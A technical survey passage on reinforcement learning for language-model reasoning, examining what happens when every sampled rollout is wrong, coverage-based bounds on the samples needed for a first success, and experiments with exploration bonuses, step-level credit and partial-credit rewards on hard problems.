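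A model that finds the right answer by eliminating wrong ones is still guessing, though, and its success has the drawbacks of any lucky guess. When a problem needs a long derivation, learning that 36 is wrong reveals little about how to derive the right answer. The model can also reach 36 through many different responses, and penalizing one of them leaves most of the others available.

### Damage from large penalties

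Rewarding a correct rollout has less and less effect as its probability approaches 1. Penalizing a wrong rollout has no such limit, because its log-probability can fall indefinitely. In a mixed group, the update also shifts probability toward the correct rollouts. An all-wrong group has none, so repeated large penalties can make one coherent attempt after another unlikely, until the model writes degenerate text.

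Nan and colleagues saw training collapse when they gave every wrong rollout a fixed advantage of −1 and every correct one +0.1. The number of fully solved problems fell sharply and wrong responses surged. This is only indirect evidence that penalties can make the output incoherent, since they tracked correctness and not whether the text still made sense. NGRPO therefore keeps its penalties small and clips them more tightly than its rewards (0.16 against 0.24). RL-ZVP is similarly sensitive. Its average accuracy was 44.3 percent with a coefficient of 1 and 40.0 percent with a coefficient of 10, both below GRPO's 46.8 percent.

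Penalizing a whole solution also penalizes the parts that were right. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, had a language model judge each step of solutions to 500 MATH problems without knowing whether the final answer was correct. In the wrong solutions, 51.5 percent of the steps were locally correct. Correct rollouts can restore the probability of any good steps they share with the wrong ones, but an all-wrong group has nothing to offset the penalty. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that even when a group included correct rollouts, penalizing the wrong ones left the correct ones barely more likely than before, or less likely, on some problems.

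To be more selective, EP-GRPO compares the model with its reference copy. In a wrong rollout, it penalizes tokens that have become more probable and encourages tokens that have become less probable. This signal remains when all the rewards are equal. However, it depends on how the model has changed, so it would still penalize a correct step that has become more probable.

### Why removing all-wrong groups can hurt

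In an experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026), leaving out all-wrong groups made GRPO worse, which should not happen if those groups have no gradient. A small neural network had to output a sequence of eight binary symbols and earned a reward only if all eight were right. A random sequence has a 1 in 256 chance of being right, and at the start about 90 percent of the groups of 32 were all wrong. Setting the loss to zero for every group with equal rewards raised GRPO's final error from 6.3 to 29.7 percent, averaged over 30 runs.

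Kaddour explains this as an anchoring effect. The trainer made four passes over each batch, and its GRPO included a KL penalty for moving away from the model that had generated the batch. An all-wrong group contributes nothing on the first pass. By later passes, the successful groups have changed the shared parameters, and the penalty pulls the model's output on the failed problems back toward what it was before those changes. All-wrong groups can therefore limit the side effects of learning from a few successes.

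The explanation is plausible but not firmly established. GRPO was erratic in this task, with a final error of 4.3 percent with one pass per batch, 37.6 percent with two and 6.3 percent with four. The masking test used only the four-pass setting. The explanation also wouldn't apply to training recipes without a KL penalty, such as *DAPO*, because they don't have this anchor.

Target Policy Optimization, the method the paper proposes, builds the anchor into its objective. It multiplies each sampled rollout's old probability by the exponential of its normalized reward, rescales the results to sum to 1, and trains the model to match them. When every rollout fails, the target equals the old probabilities. The method reached an error of 0.05 percent on the same task. With Qwen3-1.7B on graph-coloring puzzles, its average training score rose to about 0.96, while GRPO's stayed near zero for 300 steps.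 Because an all-wrong group only trains the model to keep its old probabilities, this progress must have started from groups whose rewards differed.

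## How many samples a first success costs

Penalizing wrong answers rarely makes an improbable solution likely enough to sample easily, so the model still has to find one by sampling. With success probability p, that takes 1/p rollouts on average, or a million when p is one in a million. For some environments, reinforcement learning theory has search methods that are exponentially faster than chance, but their guarantees depend on conditions that text doesn't meet. In the theorems about language models, the number of samples needed still mostly depends on how much probability the starting model gives to good solutions.

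### A combination lock and a ten-digit text

Suppose a combination lock has ten steps with ten options each. Only one option per step is right, and a wrong choice rules out success for that attempt. The only reward comes from getting all ten steps right, so random choices succeed on average once in 10^10 attempts.

Suppose the learner can see which state it is in. There are only about 20 states, because at each step the learner is either on the right path or in the dead end. Nine of the ten options at the first step lead to the dead end, which soon has a high count and a small bonus. The tenth leads to a state the learner has never seen, so a count bonus draws it back there to try the options at the second step. An efficient learner needs at most ten attempts per step, or about 100 in all. It needs no reward before the final attempt, because every wrong choice leads to the same recognizable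 dead end. Methods with such guarantees date back at least to 2002, and the number of attempts they need grows only polynomially with the number of states, options and steps.

Now suppose a model writes the ten digits as text and a verifier checks only the finished code. The state is everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. There are 10 states after one digit, 100 after two and 10^10 after ten. In general, a vocabulary of V tokens gives V^H states after H tokens. If the first digit is wrong, its billion possible completions still count as new, so a count bonus rewards them all. Even a learner that never repeated a code would need about 5 billion attempts on average, versus 10 billion for independent guesses. For this reason, Song and colleagues call a token-level version of the UCB bonus intractable.

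*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of attempts its algorithm needs grows in proportion to a quantity called coverability and polynomially with the number of steps, even if the only reward comes at the end. Coverability measures how thinly one fixed distribution must spread its probability to cover every combination of state and choice that some policy could reach. It is 20 for the visible lock and 10^10 for the ten-digit text. This guarantee shows that lacking a reward for each step isn't always a serious obstacle, but in other problems it is. The same paper constructs tasks with just two steps in which a learner needs about d² attempts if it sees a reward after each step, but exponentially many in d if it sees only the total, where d is the number of parameters that determine the reward.

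### Many solutions, few answers

Final answers do recur, so bonuses for rare answers are practical. Song and colleagues analyze the advantage of recurring answers in a simplified model, the outcome-based bandit. The bandit has K options, each representing a complete reasoning trace, and m possible answers. Each trace leads to one answer, the reward depends only on the answer, and s* of the traces lead to the correct one. Regret is the total reward the learner loses over T tries compared with giving the correct answer every time.

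One might hope that the cost would depend on the 50 or so answers and not on the vast number of traces. Without further assumptions it doesn't. For any learning method, some arrangement of the traces gives

regret ≥ constant × min(T, K/s*)

A short version of the proof places the s* winning traces at random among the K. Each trace is a winning one with probability s*/K, so the chance that the first K/(4s*) tries include a winning trace is at most 1/4. With probability at least 3/4, the learner earns no reward on any of those tries. This probability is an average over all placements, so for any given method, at least one placement makes it fail at least that often. With a million traces and 10 winning ones, that placement makes the first 25,000 tries all fail with probability at least 3/4, whether there are 50 possible answers or 50,000.

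The number of answers matters only if the learner can infer something from a failure about traces it hasn't tried. Under what Song and colleagues call strong generalization, a learner that has seen one trace ending in 36 can identify and avoid every other trace ending in 36. Each new try then produces a new answer, so the learner sees all m answers within m tries. Regret is at most of order √(mT log T), the usual rate for a bandit with m options. That rate allows for noisy rewards; with a verifier, the learner would fail at most m − 1 times.

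This asks a great deal of a language model. It would have to recognize, before writing a derivation, that the derivation will end in 36. Song and colleagues regard the assumption as idealized and also analyze a softer one, in which the learner can avoid only a fraction ρ of the traces that lead to each wrong answer it has seen. Let p* be the correct answer's share of all traces. If ρ is the same for every wrong answer, the expected number of tries before the first success is at most

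m + (1 − ρ)/p*

The published lemma omits the m, so it would imply success on the first try when ρ = 1. The omission doesn't affect the regret bound, because the bound's √(mT log T) term is large enough to absorb it. For 50 answers and a p* of 0.0001, the corrected formula gives the following limits.

| Share of a wrong answer's traces the learner can avoid | Expected tries, at most |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10,050 |
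| 90% | 1,050 |
| 99% | 150 |
| 100% | 50 |

The number of samples needed for a first success stays proportional to 1/p* until generalization is nearly perfect. Song and colleagues don't measure ρ for a real model, and they note that their assumption about ρ is unusual because it concerns the learner rather than the environment. A model would partly satisfy this assumption if an update that made one derivation of the answer 36 less likely also made other derivations of that answer less likely.

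Song and colleagues also show that a learner doesn't need to generalize if every answer has the same number of traces. Random sampling then finds all 50 answers in an average of at most about 250 attempts. But the correct answer would have a probability of 2 percent, so ordinary training would soon find it.

### Cheap rewards and expensive samples

A bandit analysis counts each try once. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) separately count the responses the learner submits for a reward and the responses it has to sample from the model. The learner can find out about a response only by sampling it. Each sampled response comes with a list of d numbers, called its features. The difference in reward between two responses is a weighted sum of the differences in their features, and the learner has to discover the weights.

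The target is the model that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength β. Coverage describes how much probability the base model already gives to the target's responses:

C = largest value of (target's probability of a response / base model's probability of it)

C is roughly the number of samples the base model needs to produce a good response by chance. If the base model writes the correct solution with probability 0.0001 and the target writes it almost always, C is about 10,000. The KL penalty limits how large C can be. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, C can't exceed e^10, or about 22,000. At that limit, if the base model's success probability were one in a million, even the target would succeed only about 2 percent of the time.

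The number of rewards the learner needs doesn't have to depend on C. The learner can work out the weights from the rewards of a few well-chosen responses, then use them to predict the reward of every other response. XPO, an earlier method that adds an exploration bonus to its training objective, needs on the order of d²/ε² rewards to come within ε of the target, however poor the coverage.

But the learner has to sample those well-chosen responses before it can choose them. Foster and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one hidden high-reward response among Y possible ones. When d is large enough, any algorithm must either submit at least Y/8 responses for a reward or draw at least

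constant × min(C, e^(1/(2β)))

samples. It can draw about C responses from the base model until the hidden one turns up. Otherwise, it has to guess parameter settings until one happens to favor the hidden response, which takes a number of guesses exponential in d.

Good coverage is therefore necessary for learning in a reasonable amount of time, though not for learning from few rewards. Needing few rewards helps little on mathematics problems with a verifier, because checking an answer takes almost no compute, while generating rollouts takes up most of each training step.

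### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose running time grows only polynomially with C. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model, and requests rewards for a pair only if the difference between the two responses' features is unlike the differences already recorded. It measures unfamiliarity in the same way as the Σ-based bonus for hidden states. The maximum number of pairs it keeps depends on d and the required precision, but not on how many pairs it draws, so extra sampling can improve the collection without requiring more rewards.

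The algorithm then fits the weights to the recorded rewards and uses them to predict the rewards of new responses. It draws more responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(predicted reward / β), a procedure called rejection sampling. Where the recorded pairs provide too little evidence, it ignores the prediction. It requests a reward for the accepted response and for an ordinary one, refits the weights and repeats.

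Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of samples is

C × (largest reward / β)² × (number of rewards requested)²

With 1,000 rewards, this is at least a million times C, so the theorem describes how the number of samples grows but doesn't give a practical sample count. The finished policy still filters the base model's output. The algorithm learns which rare responses to look for but doesn't make them common, so each response the policy gives can require about C samples.

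### Searching one token at a time

A long solution can have very poor coverage even if each of its tokens is fairly likely. If the target is twice as likely as the base model to choose the right token at each of 100 steps, C is 2^100, or about 10^30. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coefficient as the largest such ratio at any single step, which is 2 here. For the ten-digit code and a base model that guesses evenly, the token-level coefficient is about 10 and C is about 10^10.

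Their multi-turn version of SpannerSampling has a running time that depends on the smaller coefficient. It works backward from the last step, learning at each one which choices lead to high rewards later, and returns to partial solutions to sample new continuations, which is easy with text. A step could also be a longer passage, such as a lemma in a proof. The method makes a demanding assumption that a weighted sum of known features describes the target's preferences at every step, so that the features of a partial solution indicate how promising it is. Such features need not exist for a ten-digit code. The polynomial in the bound is also much worse than for the original algorithm, and Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

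Checking each step directly gives a similar reduction in samples. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model whose correct response is a single sequence of N tokens, each with k options. With a verifier that approves or rejects every partial response, the learner can try tokens at one position until it finds the right one and then move on. The number of checks grows like N × k in the worst case, compared with k^N when the verifier checks only the finished response. For the ten-digit code, that is 100 instead of 10^10. The theorem assumes that the verifier is always accurate at every step, and the paper leaves open how to learn such a verifier efficiently.

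### Coverage across a set of problems

A base model may cover most problems well and a few hardly at all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe this with the likelihood quantile Q(ε), which is the success probability that the base model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of problems. They show that reducing the error rate to ε with outcome rewards takes at least on the order of

1 / (Q(ε) × γ²)

reward checks in the worst case. The margin γ measures how clearly an ideal model of this type separates the right token from the others.

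Suppose the base model's success probability is a little over 1 percent on 90 percent of problems, and no better than random guessing on the rest. Reducing the error to 15 percent requires a number of checks proportional to about 100. Reducing it to 5 percent requires improving on the problems where the model only guesses, and the number of checks becomes proportional to k^N. In the worst case, no learning method that relies on outcome rewards and this base model can avoid this increase. A variant of policy gradient comes close to the lower bound on the number of checks.

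In a small experiment with 32 clusters of inputs and responses of 128 tokens, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^−12 on four clusters. After 4,000 steps with outcome rewards, this probability remained near zero on all four, while rewards for each token raised the average across them. With about 4 million samples in total, a chance success on any of the four was virtually impossible. Outcome rewards could have improved these clusters only through what the model learned on the others, and little could transfer because each cluster had mostly its own parameters.

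The probability that a base model gives to good solutions depends on its pretraining. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the single worst ratio C with a coverage profile:

Cov_N = chance that a response drawn from the target is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model

Coverage is measured by roughly the share of cases in which the best of N sampled responses still falls short of the target. Next-token prediction loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor guide to coverage. In a graph-reasoning task, the loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, because the loss is an average and coverage depends on the responses whose probability the model underestimates most.

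A forecast based on the average would also be far too pessimistic about long solutions. The KL divergence between the data and the model generally grows with response length, and the simplest bound puts the required number of samples at about exp(KL/ε). With a KL of 2 and a tolerated error of 10 percent, this is about 485 million samples. In the graph task, KL did grow in proportion to length, but the coverage of the fully trained models did not get worse. Sampling may therefore still find long solutions. However, the theory assumes that the pretraining data already contain good solutions to the task with reasonable frequency, which is doubtful for the hardest problems.

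### What the bounds leave open

The lower bounds describe worst cases, in which nothing points toward the hidden solution until it is found. Locks with random codes are like this, since opening one gives no information about the next. Mathematics problems, however, share lemmas and techniques, and a model that learns to use a technique on one problem may become more likely to solve another. The theorems don't establish how often this happens.

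Training on easier problems first could greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed. Suppose a solution needs five ideas, each of which the model finds 1 percent of the time. The chance of finding all five in one rollout is 10^−10, so a first success would take about 10^10 rollouts on average. If easier problems let the model learn the ideas one after another, at about 100 rollouts each, the total is about 500. The arithmetic is the same as in the visible lock, with solved problems in place of recognizable states. This approach works only if suitable easier problems exist and the model carries the ideas over to the hard one.

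*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing training problems based on the model's own performance can reduce the computation needed when the starting model is weak. The computation needed to make up for poor coverage becomes an initial amount that barely increases with the target accuracy. This is a substantial improvement for a model that has to become very accurate, but it doesn't eliminate the initial computation, which is the part that matters for a first success.

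None of these results can be used to determine how long to keep sampling a particular problem. After 1,000 failures, p is probably below 0.3 percent, so the expected wait is at least another 330 or so rollouts, but the failures put no upper limit on it. The coverage coefficient doesn't help either, because calculating it requires the probability of a correct solution that the model has not yet been seen to write.

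## Experiments on problems the model never solves

Researchers can only find out by experiment how much a model learns about one problem from its successes on others. A few studies have trained models on problems with no observed success. In most of them, exploration methods did no better than ordinary training. Bonuses for rare final answers produced more first successes during training but didn't improve results on new problems.

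### Paths through star graphs

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses problems built on star graphs, which have a central node and several branches that never fork. The prompt lists the connections in no particular order, names the center and the end of one branch, and asks for the path between them. In the hard version, the center has 10 branches and each path has 10 nodes, counting the center, so the prompt lists 90 connections.

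The task needs no outside knowledge. A model can solve it without making any choices by working back from the destination, because each node on a branch leads to only one new node. A model that picked a branch at random and copied it without mistakes would succeed 10 percent of the time. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with Dr. GRPO, never earned a reward on the hard graphs.

Dr. GRPO could hardly have changed the model under these conditions, because all the advantages were zero and the KL penalty has no gradient while the model still matches its reference copy. The run was effectively repeated sampling from the base model. Each run ended after 1,000 updates or 24 hours, whichever came first. With 32 problems per update and 5 rollouts per problem, a full 1,000 updates would have drawn 160,000 rollouts. If none succeeded, the average success probability was probably below 1 in 50,000.

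Prakash and Buvanesh tried three other methods. VinePPO and progress rewards give credit to individual steps of a solution, and Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the model to succeed at least once in N attempts. The success rate also stayed at zero with all three. They then tested a small graph with 3 branches and paths of 3 nodes, where the base model's success rate started at about 20 percent. All four methods learned this task, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO. A simple programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the hard graphs.

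### Why rewards for individual steps were also zero

VinePPO divides a solution into steps. To judge a step, it has the model write three continuations from the point just before the step and three from the point just after it:

advantage of a step = success rate after the step − success rate before the step

If one of the three continuations sampled from before the step succeeds and two of the three sampled from after it succeed, the advantage is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If all six fail, the advantage is 0. VinePPO assigns more rewards than GRPO, but they all depend on the same verifier accepting a finished answer. A step that brings the model closer to the solution earns nothing unless some continuation succeeds.

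The extra continuations provide more chances of a first success, but they also made each update about five times slower. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore trained the two step-based methods for about five times as long, and neither method produced a success.

Progress rewards use a separate helper model to write the continuations:

weight of a step = advantage of the rollout + 5 × (helper's success rate after the step − before it)

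The default helper takes the best of four attempts by the base model. It didn't help because the base model always failed. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger helpers. The first had trained on graphs with 5 branches and paths of 5 nodes, and solved about 65 percent of the hard graphs. The second had trained on a mixture of both sizes and solved about 85 percent. The experiments all used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it could clearly learn to solve the hard graphs with suitable training.

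With these helpers, about 50 and 60 percent of the step advantages were nonzero. The model being trained still never solved a hard graph, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the model being trained. A strong helper can finish partial solutions that the weaker model can't, so the weaker model may be unable to use a step that was useful to the helper.

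Noise may also have contributed. If a helper succeeded 65 percent of the time from every point, no step would make a difference, but with only three continuations per estimate, the success rates before and after a step would still differ about two-thirds of the time by chance. At 85 percent, they would differ about half the time. The observed share of nonzero advantages therefore doesn't show that the advantages contained useful information. The training also multiplied them by 5, and there were no successful rollouts to counteract misleading advantages.

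### A diversity objective that penalizes every failure

Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning was the only method in the study meant to make the model's attempts more varied. Let f be the probability that a rollout fails. With N = 8, the method assigns these weights:

correct rollout: +8f⁷ / (1 − f⁸)

wrong rollout: −8(1 − f⁷) / (1 − f⁸)

At f = 0.99, a correct rollout gets about +97 and a wrong one about −7. The formulas don't work at f = 1, so the trainer caps f just below 1. This method penalizes every rollout in an all-wrong group, unlike the pass@k estimators that give each one a weight of zero. Prakash and Buvanesh limited the weights to between −3 and +3, but −3 is still a larger penalty than the −1 that made training collapse for Nan and colleagues.

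With the usual weak KL penalty, responses grew quickly and ended up repeating the same characters. A stronger penalty that decreased during training prevented this, but the model still solved no problems. The method failed even on graphs with 5 branches and paths of 5 nodes, which Dr. GRPO learned to solve.

Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the collapse to weights that grow as failure becomes more likely, but under the formulas only the weight for correct rollouts grows. The weight for wrong rollouts stays between −7 and −8 at any failure rate, before the limit of −3 applies. A more likely cause is that wrong rollouts greatly outnumber correct ones, leaving little or nothing to offset the penalties.

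The study is narrower than its title. It used one small model and one artificial task, and it didn't test entropy bonuses or any bonus for rare answers or unfamiliar reasoning. It shows convincingly that finer credit for individual steps can't make up for the lack of a first correct solution. Mixing suitable easier graphs into the training data did work.

### Entropy, clipping and pass@k on hard mathematics

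Qu and colleagues tested several exploration methods on math problems. Their hard set has 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They trained on these problems with groups of 8 rollouts and a limit of 16,384 tokens, and tracked the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 8 tries.

Adding an entropy bonus and a KL penalty kept the share of solvable problems close to that of ordinary GRPO throughout training. Entropy rose sharply early in the run and never returned to its earlier level. Raising the upper clipping bound didn't make meaningfully more problems solvable either. It also increased entropy, which surprised the researchers because that objective has no term that rewards entropy.

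A higher clipping bound has no effect on a group whose solutions are all wrong, so the rise in entropy must have started in other groups. Qu and colleagues trace it to the rare successes. A correct solution to a hard problem contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The higher bound allows a larger increase in their probability, but one update isn't enough to make the model reproduce the whole solution. The update mainly makes the model's usual choices less likely and raises the probability of words such as "wait" and "maybe", which tend to come before uncertain passages. After many such updates, the model samples almost at random. This explanation fits the rise in entropy, but they didn't test it separately.

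In the pass@k runs, a larger k consistently lowered both the share of solvable problems and the average reward. Qu and colleagues give two reasons. Pass@k training needs a first success, and after that it gives part of the credit to wrong rollouts, which narrows the gap between right and wrong. In a group of 8 with one success, their estimator gives these weights:

| k | Correct rollout | Each wrong rollout |
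|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 8 and 8 rollouts, the gap disappears. Qu and colleagues treat these weights as rewards and apply standard reinforcement learning, which in GRPO means subtracting the group's mean. Every advantage would then be zero, no matter how many rollouts were correct. They mention k = 8 as an example of a larger value and list up to 8 rollouts per problem. If they combined the two, that run had no reward signal. Its failure would then come from the choice of group size and be weak evidence about pass@k training in general. Walder and Karkhanis avoided this problem by using groups of 16 with k = 8.

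### How unsolvable the hard problems were

Fresh samples solved some of the problems in the "hard set" before any training. Across the set, the average success rate was 0.57 percent and pass@16 was 7.4 percent. This is possible because 128 failures on a problem don't rule out a success rate of a percent or two. Both figures would fit if, for example, a fifth of the problems had a success rate of about 3 percent and the rest had a rate of zero.

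Ordinary GRPO, with no exploration bonus, made considerable progress on this set:

| Problems | Measure | Before training | After GRPO on the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set | pass@1 | 0.6% | 13.6% |
| Hard set | pass@16 | 7.4% | 32.9% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 48.1% | 49.6% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@16 | 77.3% | 81.4% |
| HMMT 2025 | pass@1 | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | pass@16 | 53.0% | 63.8% |

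These results are hard to reconcile with Qu and colleagues' statement that training for long enough yields a reward on only about 6 percent of the hard problems. Six percent of 256 is about 15 problems, while a pass@16 of 32.9 percent corresponds to about 84. The tests of exploration methods allowed about 16,000 tokens and 8 tries, while the evaluation in the table allowed about 32,000 tokens and 16 tries, which probably explains part of the difference. Training on some problems may also have made others solvable.

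The negative results therefore show only that entropy bonuses, higher clipping and pass@k training added nothing to what ordinary GRPO achieved, not that the model learned nothing from these problems. The model seems to have been able to solve many of them, but just too rarely for a correct answer to appear in 128 samples, and GRPO could learn from the occasional success.

In a smaller experiment, Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem. The reward often stayed at zero until one rollout happened to be correct, after which the model learned the problem quickly. Guided training, in which the model starts from part of a human-written solution, makes a correct rollout much more likely.

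### Bonuses for rare answers on 996 unsolved problems

Song and colleagues report a more favorable result in an appendix. From their easy and medium training sets, they selected the 996 problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had failed in all 512 attempts. They then trained on only these problems with GRPO, UCB-Con and Batch, using three random seeds for each method.

With either bonus, the model solved more of the 996 problems than with GRPO and produced more distinct answers. This is the strongest direct evidence that an exploration bonus can help a model find first successes, since all three methods used the same model, problems and verifier. But none of the three meaningfully improved results on the test problems, which is why Song and colleagues describe the experiment as rather artificial.

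"Solved" means that at least one rollout gave the correct final answer during training, which is easy to meet in a long run. If the runs lasted 700 steps with 256 problems per step, as in the main experiments, the trainer would have visited each problem about 180 times and drawn about 1,440 rollouts for it. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each rollout would have about a 76 percent chance of solving it at least once in that many samples, even if it learned nothing. The comparison with GRPO is therefore much more informative than any absolute count of solved problems.

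Three explanations could account for the advantage over GRPO. The bonuses may have led the model to better reasoning, prevented the loss of variety that GRPO causes, or led it to try plausible answers until it reached the correct one by chance. Guessing is a real possibility because the base model gives so few different answers to each problem.

The lack of improvement on test problems is most consistent with guessing. A new technique should sometimes help with other problems, but a model learns little it can reuse from reaching one correct answer by elimination. This evidence is indirect, because Song and colleagues didn't report checking the reasoning in the successful rollouts. The model might also have learned useful new methods that were too specialized to help on the benchmarks.

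In contrast, ordinary GRPO on the 256 hard problems of Qu and colleagues raised pass@16 on HMMT 2025 by almost 11 percentage points, so training on very hard problems can improve results on other problems. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of their different results. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a newer model that writes much longer solutions, which may give it more room to derive an answer correctly and less need for a lucky guess.

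### The dispute over large numbers of samples

Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable. Yue and colleagues (2025) concluded from their results at large k that it mostly makes a model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in their paper on the ProRL method that prolonged training extends what a model can solve. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites ProRL as showing that training on a mixture of reasoning puzzles can raise pass@k on a reasoning task left out of the training data.

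Both findings can be true. Competition mathematics is common in pretraining data, so a base model may already solve most of the problems that a small trained model could learn. An unusual kind of puzzle leaves more room for improvement.

The dispute also depends on how many samples are used to decide whether a model can solve a problem. Suppose training raises the success probability on a problem from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its pass@1,024 rises from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, so an evaluator who draws 1,024 samples would usually conclude that the model had learned to solve a new problem. An evaluator who draws a million would have found correct solutions both before and after training. Either way, the change is valuable to someone training the model, because groups with at least one correct solution become almost 100 times as common.

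### A rise in pass@1,024 that levels off

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how solvability changes during training by tracking pass@1,024 in the early stages. They applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, without first training them on worked examples of reasoning. Their largest model has a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active for each token.

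Pass@1,024 rose at first and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues conclude that each side of the 2025 dispute describes part of the process. In their account, the model first discovers ways of reasoning that pretraining left dormant, then becomes more reliable at using them.

The timing is informative, but the early rise may have a more ordinary explanation. Before reinforcement learning, a base model rarely works through a problem step by step. The reward had separate parts for a correct answer and for following the required format, and the length limit doubled every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Some problems may have become solvable simply because the model learned to write out its work, finish its answers properly and use more tokens.

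The format reward is also additive, so it can guide the model even when every answer in a group is wrong. Unlike a novelty bonus, it rewards something that a successful solution needs and that the trainer can specify in advance.

Tang and colleagues compared ways of learning from unlikely tokens on a 104-billion-parameter model. *DAPO* and CISPO both reduced the share of all-wrong groups much faster than GRPO did. *DAPO* uses a higher clipping bound, while CISPO keeps every token in the update and limits only its weight. CISPO learned fastest but was the least stable, and *DAPO* fell between CISPO and GRPO in both speed and stability.

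Different starting points may explain why this seems to contradict the finding of Qu and colleagues that a higher clipping bound didn't make more problems solvable. Tang and colleagues trained a base model that hadn't yet learned to reason at length, so many of its all-wrong groups probably came from problems it was close to being able to solve. Learning faster from its first successes would soon help with those. Qu and colleagues started from a model that already reasoned well and kept only the problems it still failed.

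Tang and colleagues believe the leveling off means that training had reached the limits of what the model knew from pretraining, because reinforcement learning can't supply a concept or proof technique that the pretraining data lacked. But pass@1,024 would also level off if the model had the knowledge it needed and never found the right combination of ideas for the remaining problems, since all-wrong groups don't contribute to training. The curve alone is consistent with both explanations. A larger model did reach higher accuracy, with the trillion-parameter model scoring 89.1 percent on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps and the 104-billion-parameter model scoring 71.7 percent after 5,200.

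### New problems for a model that searches documents

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026) found the reverse of the usual pattern on questions that require looking up documents. The paper measures pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds with up to T searches per attempt. More attempts can't make up for too few searches if the model needs the result of one search to know what to look for next. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first identify the director.

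The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions. Half were comparison questions, whose two searches don't depend on each other, and half were bridge questions like the one about the director. They tested the model on 100 new questions of each kind and on 100 mathematics problems, for which it had no search tool. The table shows how many problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt on the document questions.

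| Test problems | Base model | After GRPO | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searches | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, pass@1 fell from 36.3 to 33.5 percent after training. The trained model overtook the base model at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where the base model overtook the trained model as the number of attempts grew.

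The numbers are small, and if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22 percent of the time. Combining the two kinds of document question gives 10 gains and 2 losses. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4 percent of the time, but both results come from a single training run. The counts also change by a few problems when sampling is repeated. The trained model solved 80 bridge questions with up to two searches, 78 with up to three and 81 with up to five, although extra searches shouldn't make a question harder.

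The paper claims that the trained model solved questions the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. Sixty-four failed attempts by the base model can't establish this. The claim also conflicts with the paper's conclusion that training shifted probability among strategies the base model already had, since the base model should then occasionally succeed too. On the five newly solved bridge questions, the base model's attempts had found the linking fact in the first search but failed to use it properly in the second. The base model probably needed more than 64 attempts or a little training to solve these questions, not an entirely new strategy.

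The run with a novelty bonus ended early, at step 700, and solved 78 bridge questions. Compared with the base model, it gained four questions and lost three. The ordinary run had also solved 78 at step 850, so its entire lead over the bonus run appeared in the last 150 steps. The comparison gives no good reason to think the bonus helped or hurt. There still seems to be no clear demonstration from 2026 that a bonus alone can get a model to solve problems it never solved before, with sound reasoning and better results on new problems.

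## Other ways to obtain a first correct rollout

The interventions that have helped most with unsolved problems give partial credit for incomplete solutions, add easier problems to the training data, start the model partway along a known solution, or change the prompt or the model that produces the rollouts. None of these rewards novelty. In most cases the trainer supplies information about the task that a novelty bonus lacks, and the benefit depends on how well that information fits the problem.

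### Partial credit for programs that pass some tests

A trainer can rank wrong programs by how many tests they pass. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used this ranking on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a text syntax for the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in that form during pretraining. A factory's only working parts are pullers, which remove the color at the front of the tape and route the robot by that color, and painters, which add a color at the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

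Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Over the 100 test puzzles, that would amount to 12,800 failures, which puts the average success probability below about 0.02 percent. GRPO with a reward for passing every test made no progress.

The researchers then used the share of tests passed as the reward. If four wrong programs pass 2, 5, 5 and 8 of 10 tests, their rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and GRPO gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A novelty bonus would also produce unequal advantages, but this reward favors the program that does more of what the task requires.

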